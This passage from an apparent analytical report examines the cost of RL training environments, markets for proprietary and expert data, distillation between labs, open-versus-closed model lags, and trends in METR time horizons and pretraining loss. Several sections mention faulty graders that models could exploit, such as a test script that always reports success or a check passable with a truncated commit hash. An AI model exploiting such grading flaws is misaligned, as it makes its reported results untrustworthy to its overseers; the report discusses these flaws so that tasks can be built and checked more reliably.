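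Public figures for spending on tasks are much smaller and less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but it is unclear whether it did. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

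At $1 billion a year and $1,000 a task, a company can buy a million tasks a year. If they last two years, it never has more than two million in use, or about 106 for each O*NET statement. Keeping 1,000 per statement in use would cost $9.4 billion a year. Spending at that rate would have added about 13 percent to Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses of $17.5 billion, when revenue was $17 billion. Nolan also reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A company that can raise such sums could pay for the middle case if it expected to earn the money back from the tasks. The most expensive case, at about $188 billion a year for renewal, is unaffordable unless revenue grows many times over.

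Investors expect demand for training tasks to grow. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who writes, sells and grades the questions for large models?") reports that the data company AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a start-up that builds simulated companies with codebases, support tickets, email and chat. These environments suit longer tasks, which use more compute per rollout.

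Buyers, meanwhile, have become more careful. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, says that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They compare training results with and without a vendor's data, and blacklist vendors whose data is bad. A trace of someone using software still sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420), and a record of a complete work session for about 10,000 yuan. These records are raw materials for tasks, so their prices don't show whether Mechanize's price forecast came true, but they do suggest that buyers will pay a lot for data they can't generate themselves.

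### Tasks that AI builds

AI systems can already build some kinds of environments for a tiny fraction of these prices. Coding is furthest along because public repositories contain millions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. A pull request that fixes a bug often comes with a description of the bug, a working solution and a test.

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned about 572,000 pull requests into 45,320 environments. One AI agent reads the repository for installation instructions, another builds a container with the right software versions, and a third writes the test script. The pipeline then runs the script, which must fail on the code before the original programmer's fix and pass on the code after it. A final agent checks the logs for shortcuts, such as a script that always reports success. Construction cost $891,000, or less than $20 per environment.

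Reported costs are even lower for other pipelines. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports 9 to 48 cents for a coding environment in one of five common languages, depending on the language and the model that builds it. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a total of $302 for 1,118 synthetic app environments. *WebAnything* (2026) reports a mean of $2.63 per site for an early batch of 85 websites, compared with the $20,000 that vendors charged for a copy.

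The $2.63 excludes some model calls and the cost of running the browsers. Only 59 of the 85 sites passed the project's checks, and the standards for passing changed during the project. In GUI-GENESIS, 17 percent of environments never passed the pipeline's verification, but the researchers kept them so that the training set would match the one used for real apps. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about this kind of product, a hastily generated website that is too buggy to train on.

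Reuse can also lower the cost of later tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines environments, so that one task might require an agent to carry information between several of them. A pool of 100 environments yielded 51,566 candidate tasks for about 4,000 tokens each, or 6 cents at $15 per million tokens. Each new environment can be combined with those already in the pool. This is good evidence for one part of the long-run claim, that each round makes the next one cheaper. However, the figure covers only building the environments, and it cost extra to write each task and decide whether to accept it.

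Model developers use such pipelines too. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes building coding and terminal environments automatically, and Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At least for coding, some laboratories still rely on mass-produced tasks, although Erdil and colleagues had predicted that companies would move away from them. Meanwhile, the market for expert-made tasks is growing.

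### The cost of checking

Fu and colleagues give the clearest comparison between the cost of building tasks and the cost of finding the good ones. After building the tasks, they spent another $576,000 having models attempt them and sorting them by difficulty, after which only about 9,000 environments remained. The total cost was $163 per remaining environment, more than eight times the cost of building one.

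Some of the rejected environments were sound but too easy. In one, the bug report named the file to edit and the text to change. Others were faulty. In one of these, the bug report required a check on a full commit hash, the long code that identifies a version of a program, but the first seven characters were enough to pass the test. The automatic before-and-after check can't catch this fault, because the original fix passes. To find it, a person or model has to compare the bug report's requirements with what the test measures.

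Difficulty checks also become more expensive as tasks get longer. A model with a 2 percent pass rate will fail 64 attempts in a row about 27 percent of the time, and 128 in a row about 8 percent of the time. At $7.50 per rollout, 128 attempts cost $960, nearly fifty times what Fu and colleagues paid to build an environment. A company can save some of this money by measuring the pass rate during training, but then it also pays to train on the bad tasks. If rollouts grow fivefold a year, as Erdil and colleagues assumed, token prices have to fall just as fast to keep the cost of these checks constant.

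AI can do part of the inspection, as the log-reading agent does, but a model that misinterprets a request when writing a task may make the same mistake when checking the grader. Human reviewers also miss problems. Programmers screened the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet Huxiu cites an audit of 138 of them that found substantial problems in 59.4 percent. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark.

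Checking a sample of tasks is cheaper than checking all of them, but it can miss bad ones. *CrossEnv* reports a test of 100 finished tasks. Every reference solution ran correctly and received full marks, and leaving out a required step prevented a full score in the cases tested. With no failures in a random sample of 100, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, which would mean 1,500 bad tasks in a collection of 50,000. The sample wouldn't identify them, and the test didn't look for unexpected ways to cheat.

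Ready-made answers are much scarcer outside coding. A merged bug fix shows that the task is possible and often comes with a test, while a contract or a business plan rarely comes with anything similar. According to Kourabi and Patel, in January 2026 people still wrote most of the rubrics that judging models use to grade such work. If AI wrote all 18.8 million tasks in the middle case for free, and an expert at $400 an hour spent one hour checking each, the checking would still cost $7.5 billion and take about 9,400 years of full-time work. The total bill for the tasks would fall by only 60 percent.

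## Proprietary data and how long its advantage lasts

A company can hire lawyers to write and check tasks, but nobody it hires could recreate an insurer's files on ten thousand disputed claims. Long-run AI progress may depend on private data like this, because public material doesn't teach some kinds of work. The data may also give whoever holds it a lead that rivals can't close.

Proprietary data can improve AI models in general without giving any one company a lead, and the reverse is also possible. If ten insurers each sell their records to every AI company, models get better at insurance and nobody gains a lead. If one insurer keeps the only good records, its own model may stay ahead for years while everyone else's remain poor at handling claims.

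### Four kinds of private data

AI companies receive users' conversations as a by-product of their service. These conversations show what people want and where the model fails, and new ones arrive every day. AI companies see little of organisations' internal workflows, which are the emails, tickets, drafts and decisions through which work gets done. These workflows include steps that finished documents leave out.

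Commissioned expert work is data that specialists produce for a fee. Mercor, a San Francisco company that organises such work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that about 91 percent of this came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, so most of the price pays for labour. A rival willing to pay the same rates can therefore commission much the same data.

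EconoTimes reports that an open Qwen model's pass rate on a separate 480-task benchmark rose from 16.1 to 27.3 percent after it trained on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists. At $1,000 a task, the training set would cost less than $2 million. The result comes from Mercor, which sells this kind of data, but it suggests that a company can make a large gain on a particular kind of work without a secret archive.

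Purchased environments are the easiest to match, since a vendor can sell the same one to several laboratories.

| Kind of data | Example | How a rival could get something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | A programmer's session with a coding agent | Attract its own users, or train on the leading model's answers |
| Internal workflows | An insurer's emails, tickets and settled claims | Make a deal with another insurer |
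| Commissioned expert work | A lawyer's worked analysis of a contract | Hire similar experts |
| Purchased environments | A copy of an office application, with tasks | Buy the same product, unless another buyer has exclusive rights |

### Who may train on what

Businesses are wary of letting an AI company learn from their records. Forethought wrote in September 2026 that the winning pitch to them was "we will never train on your data".

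Such promises keep much of the work inside companies out of the training loop. A business customer can still report that a model mishandles its invoices, and the lab can then create artificial invoices that pose the same difficulty. This works for faults the customer can describe, but not for habits that nobody in the company has written down.

The laboratories also restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms limit this use, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

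### Whether companies will sell

A company that gives its data to an AI company risks helping its competitors, because the AI company can sell them a model trained on that data. Forethought still expects many firms to make a deal once AI can learn a job from as little experience as a person needs.

Suppose an insurer expects its private data to add $20 million to its future profits, while a model trained on the data would create $200 million of value across the economy. If the AI company can capture half of that value, any price between $20 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay partly in their own shares. It thinks few firms sell today because models trained on their data would still create much less value than in this example.

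Forethought puts more weight on exclusive fine-tuning, in which an AI company trains a model on one firm's records and the contract allows only that firm to use it. The firm keeps its advantage, but the model learns more slowly than it would from the whole industry's pooled records. Such deals would spread AI through the economy, but the general model wouldn't learn from these firms' records. The training loop would then recycle less data from the new fields where it most needs data.

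Either deal could fail. Owners may want to run their own business, or hold out for a larger share of the gains. They may not trust the AI company to keep the agreement, and employees may resist training their replacements. Laws on customer data could also delay a deal, although Forethought doubts this would matter much. It expects competition to overcome most refusals, since a firm without AI would struggle against a rival that had adopted it.

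A holdout's bargaining power depends on how replaceable its data is. If twenty insurers have similar records, an AI company needs only a few of them, and those that wait may find no buyer. A manufacturer with the only records of a rare process is in a much stronger position. Forethought's prediction is therefore most convincing for common jobs in competitive industries.

Some companies already sell their internal data. In August 2026, Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* reported that Mercor was looking for failed or acquired start-ups and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, Slack messages, emails, files and recorded meetings. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor also wants access to the code of start-ups that are still operating, and says a few of their technology chiefs have agreed. Huxiu reports that a friend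 at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable AI application to stop making products and sell his data instead, and that the prices tempted him.

Failed start-ups readily sell their records because they have no competitive position to protect. A model may learn to use ordinary office tools from these records, but they over-represent companies whose decisions went badly. Firms with the most useful workflows have the most reason to refuse to sell their records.

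Large platforms can choose their partners. Barber and Denain say that OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic's with Benchling on biology, probably include help with building environments or tasks. Amazon instead sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

### Returns to more of the same data

Having more data gives a company less of a lead when each extra record adds less than the one before. For example, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose an insurer's forecast of next month's claims is off by 20 percent after 13 weeks of records, and all of that error is of this kind. The error should fall to 10 percent after a year and 5 percent after four years. A rival that started three years later would be only 5 percentage points behind at the end of its first year.

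This arithmetic only partly applies to general models, because it describes adding more of the same kind of data. An AI company's first thousand records of how hospitals schedule surgery could be worth far more than its next million conversations about recipes. Outside coding, AI companies' main shortage is, in Forethought's terms, one of coverage rather than quantity.

### How advantages leak

A rival can get some of the benefit of private data without seeing it, by training on the answers of a model that learned from it. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said that Moonshot, for example, had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

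The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and wrote that it had significantly shortened development and lowered its cost, but they gave no figure for the time saved. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, though both came out months after the original R1 and could only have helped later versions. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

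In November, Reuters cited a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and nobody has published the test that would settle the question, which is to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with American models' output and one without.

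A small amount of such data can be useful. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A team that has the answers can reuse them without paying for the original model again. The researchers warned that relying on such distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

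Chinese laboratories can also buy from the same suppliers as American ones. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes reported that Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, while its competitor AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's 2 percent is probably $6 million to $8 million. Those sales may grow, because Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

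What the vendors sold is harder to establish. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to Chinese work, but its evidence varied and doesn't show that all of them sold environments. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But bayesiansapien (2026), summarising the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that Chinese laboratories tend to build their own RL data and environments because they think the data industry's quality is poor.

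Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers, and that Mercor's chief executive denied the company was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even a vendor that doesn't pass on a client's data learns from one contract which mistakes matter, how to write a good rubric and which experts to hire, and this makes it better at the next.

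A company can also lose its data advantage through theft. In March 2026, a hacking group claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the asking price for a non-exclusive copy was reportedly $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors every day. Outsiders don't know how much of the data was training data and how much was personal information about the experts. Kannegieter is more concerned that companies will invest less in specialised data if others can steal it.

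### The gap between open and closed models

One rough measure of how long advantages last is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

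Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several other estimates, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives one based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---:|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General capability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| General capability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 4 months |
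| Task length, September 2026 (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's two estimates of general capability moved slightly toward a wider gap. Measuring the lag on a single date can also mislead, because it grows until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

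Benchmarks may understate the difference in useful work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received in early 2025. But it also says that by August 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had produced Anthropic's revenue. The comparison also leaves out private models, so the best laboratories' lead is probably longer than the table suggests.

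The lag between open and closed models reflects differences in compute, algorithms and engineering as well as data, so the lag alone can't show how long a data advantage lasts. But if private data alone gave closed models a lead of several years, it would be hard to explain why the total gap is so short. Private data could still be necessary despite the short gap, because open models may have caught up partly by copying models that learned from it. In that case, someone still had to collect the data first.

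A company can keep a four-month lead indefinitely if it keeps finding new data. Whether the lead is worth the spending depends on how much the company earns while it is ahead. If a new dataset adds $100 million a month to profits until rivals match it, a four-month lead covers up to $400 million of spending, and a one-year lead covers up to $1.2 billion. Faster copying therefore reduces what companies will invest to stay ahead. They would still have reason to buy data that makes their product useful enough to attract new customers, even if rivals soon offered the same improvement.

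### What companies pay for exclusivity

Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A $20,000 copy of a website would then cost $80,000 to $100,000. The higher price may only replace the seller's lost sales. If five laboratories would each have paid $20,000, a vendor that sells to only one of them must charge $100,000 to earn the same revenue.

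A laboratory that accepts such a price must think keeping the environment from its rivals is worth at least $60,000. That suggests it expects some lead, though a lead of even a few months might justify the price. The founders' figures don't show how many buyers choose exclusivity. Some laboratories build their own environments instead, partly because buying one can reveal what they plan to train.

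General Intuition, which grew out of the video-game clip-sharing platform Medal, made a bigger bet on the scarcity of its data. It trains agents on Medal's collection of clips, which grows by about 2 billion a year. It rejected a reported $500 million offer from OpenAI, and by June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of just over $2 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*.

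The planned valuation was about four times OpenAI's offer, but investors were also paying for the company's researchers and its chance of building a successful product. The refusal is good evidence that the owners thought their data was worth more if they kept it, though it doesn't show that they were right or that the advantage will last. Medal's users keep adding clips of new games, which gives the owners one protection that an old archive lacks.

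### Data as stored labour

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues that AI will make much private data less valuable. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he describes data that teaches a skill as "embodied labor", because someone had to call all the customers or work through all the case studies to produce it. If AI agents can do the same work cheaply, a competitor can reproduce the data without the years of effort that went into the original.

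McGrew also recalls that finance companies once expected to beat general models by training their own on private data. He says the next generation of GPT outperformed all of their models, because the ability to reason about new information mattered more than memorising old information. On this view, AI progress shortens the time a data advantage lasts and lowers the cost of data for later rounds of the training loop.

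McGrew makes an exception for data that customers entrust to a company to use on their behalf. His financial adviser knows his portfolio and goals, which helps her recommend his next investment but doesn't make her a more skilled adviser. Data like this could help a company keep customers for years, but it would add little support to the claim that AI progress can be sustained for decades, because the model would become more useful to one person without becoming more capable in general.

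He puts Cursor's and Tesla's data "in the middle" because there is so much of it. A rival can't easily imitate millions of real reactions from programmers or drivers. He adds that a model trained on users' data may memorise something about one person and reveal it to another.

McGrew's argument is weaker where the model is less skilled than the people whose work it would replace. Case studies written by AI contain the AI's mistakes, and someone has to find them. Mercor's revenue grew by 70 percent in the year after the interview, so laboratories evidently still found expert labour worth buying. If models match those experts, the argument will apply to more of what Mercor sells.

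Some proprietary data can't be recreated with more labour because it records past events. An AI agent can call an insurer's customers tomorrow, but it can't learn how they would have described an accident on the day it happened, or observe a settlement that the insurer negotiated in private. A competitor can collect its own records of future claims, but it still has to wait for those claims to settle, which may take five years.

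## Trend data, historical comparisons and the record of forecasts

The current wave of RL is about two years old, long enough to ask whether progress has slowed as companies moved their compute into it. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, which includes RL, grew from 5 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 percent. By most measures progress sped up over those years, when it should have slowed if RL had already run into steeply falling returns.

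### The length of tasks that models can complete

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon passes 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, and models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

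METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of frontier models doubling about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster lately. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

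By May 2026 the models had become too capable for METR's test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measurement is becoming more difficult. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

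METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect the trend because it multiplies old and new horizons equally, but an error that grows with task length would. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, they finished faster than a typical expert would have, and the true horizons of recent models are longer than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

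Even a perfectly measured trend in time horizons can't be extended for decades. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every four months would pass 12 billion hours in ten years, or about six million years of one person's work. No such task exists, and nobody could time one. At some point the horizon will stop corresponding to anything people want done, whether or not the models keep improving.

### Checkable answers and judgement

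The November update also reported tests on work that is hard to grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The following month, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed spaces that are continuously equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the six papers, whose main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A company working on such a problem can run as many attempts as it can pay for and discard the failures, because it needs only one success. METR's staff, by contrast, had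 to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it would teach them anything.

The contrast fits the second premise of the long-run claim, which requires graders that can tell good work from bad. But the comparison isn't clean, because METR tested public models and the proof came from a stronger model that OpenAI has not released. Finding out how much of the gap is due to grading would require giving both kinds of work to the same model.

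### Pretraining loss and the credit due to RL

Companies were also improving their pretrained models as RL grew, so faster progress in that period doesn't prove that RL caused it. Pretraining loss can help separate the two effects. It is the average of −log p over text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this measure does not depend on RL, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI to use loss as a basis for limits on AI development.

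A column on Sina Finance gives the figures Anthropic released for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss but gained only 10 points. Across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, the score rose from 130 to 140, also with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. Some of that gain comes from the longer thinking that RL makes useful.

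Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. This is the best evidence so far that RL produced large gains in released models.

Pretraining progress then picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*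 (2026).

Nobody can credit the 2026 gains to RL the way the table allows for 2024, because a new model now starts from a much better pretrained one. A better start also makes RL more productive, as the chess experiments showed. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to apply its current RL to an old base model and publish the result.

It is also puzzling that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching jump in early 2026. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied across OpenAI's models. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so improving either skill can raise its score.

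If they are right, a steady capability trend could hide a change in its causes. RL may have supplied most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and a smaller share in 2026, with pretraining making up the difference. It is equally possible that RL contributed as much as before and the lower loss has not yet raised scores. The first possibility would be bad news for the training loop despite the steady trend.

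### Why the loss fell

One possible explanation is that the fall was a single catch-up. OpenAI spent 2025 on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI described in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms.

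The arithmetic gives this some support. The two rates average about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026. The recent pace is about three times that average, compared with seven times the earlier rate. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, which METR thinks is partly because Anthropic never had such a flat period. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared point by point.

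Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though he notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Some of what looks like a pretraining gain may have begun as an RL gain. Models trained with RL can write solutions, explanations and code for the next model's pretraining, and RL-trained specialists can pass on their skills through distillation. Lambert says that developers now mix reasoning traces into the stage before RL, and that it is unclear whether a pure base model still exists. Another possibility is that OpenAI's held-out code includes code written by its own models. Later models trained on similar output would then predict that code better without being more capable in general.

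The compute estimates make better data or methods more plausible than brute force. If the two companies' combined compute tripled each year, pretraining compute only about doubled between early 2024 and late 2026, because pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 percent. But OpenAI could have concentrated its part of that compute in a few large runs. Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same base model with and without synthetic data, which would measure the role of that data.

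### One speed-up or two

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four capability measures by checking how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

METR used confidential information from Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing AI research, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.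 Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation, which is that each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale RL. The slope of the industry's trend roughly doubled in 2024, but only OpenAI had sped up. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025. The frontier isn't now moving at four times its original pace, as it should be if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry.

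The two explanations have different consequences for the fourth premise, that each round of the loop lowers the cost of the next. METR's explanation would mean the loop has started to speed itself up, while nostalgebraist's would mean that RL gave each company one lasting increase in speed and that there may not be another.

Part of that increase may be temporary. The share of compute going to post-training rose elevenfold in under three years, or about 2.4-fold a year, but it has reached 55 percent and can't double again. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year throughout, RL compute grew about sixfold a year while its share was rising, and its growth must slow to 2.5-fold once the share stops rising. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, the yearly gain from this source then falls by half. Better tasks, better pretrained models or automated research could compensate.

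### Dividing past progress among compute, algorithms and data

Economists of technology usually attribute to "algorithms" any progress that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of this progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss would have depended on which data each model had seen.

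Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year. Data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

That supports Millidge for small models and pretraining, but Patel and Han warn against extending the conclusion further. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than it would help large ones. And the main value of better model designs may be that they make huge training runs possible, which experiments on small runs can't show.

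*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, examines an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual innovations from small models, the researchers could account for less than a tenfold gain, and the wider literature accounted for less than a further tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of compute. With that switch included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

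The common finding is that progress in algorithms depends on scale. If compute stops growing, a design whose advantage increases with compute stops gaining on the alternatives, so the efficiency gains that might have offset the slowdown shrink too. The fifth premise, growing inputs, therefore matters more than it would if algorithms improved independently of scale.

These studies leave out RL. They do suggest that the loop would have to supply new data, because engineers can only filter the existing web so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend the existing supply, and they think pretraining progress would stall if it can't. They also mention Ryan Greenblatt's more hopeful point that many past data improvements look like the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error.

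### Scoring dated forecasts

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt rejected the argument that RL had so far used poor environments and that good ones would soon produce a jump above the trend. He argued that companies had been improving their environments all along, so past trends already included the benefit. He added that straight lines in AI come from many hard-won advances, each of which feels like a huge deal from the inside.

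He also extended the trend, expecting models to pass half of month-long software tasks within three years, provided the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. At about that time, GPT-5 had the longest horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time), at 2 hours and 17 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, so his forecast implied a doubling every 5.8 months and a horizon of roughly five hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR changed its task suite in between, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. His deadline is still two years away, but the forecast already looks too slow.

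His narrower claim has held up better. Progress did exceed the trend, but better environments are only one possible explanation, along with better pretraining, more RL compute and AI-assisted research. He was less accurate about automation. He doubted that AI systems would soon build good environments largely by themselves, but within a year of his essay, research groups had pipelines that built coding environments for a few dollars, though most of the results needed expensive filtering. His guess at the scale was good. He calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and Lambert now describes frontier RL as running across about a million.

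Lambert's figures allow a check on Ord's late-2025 expectation that the cheap phase of RL scaling would soon end:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---:|---:|
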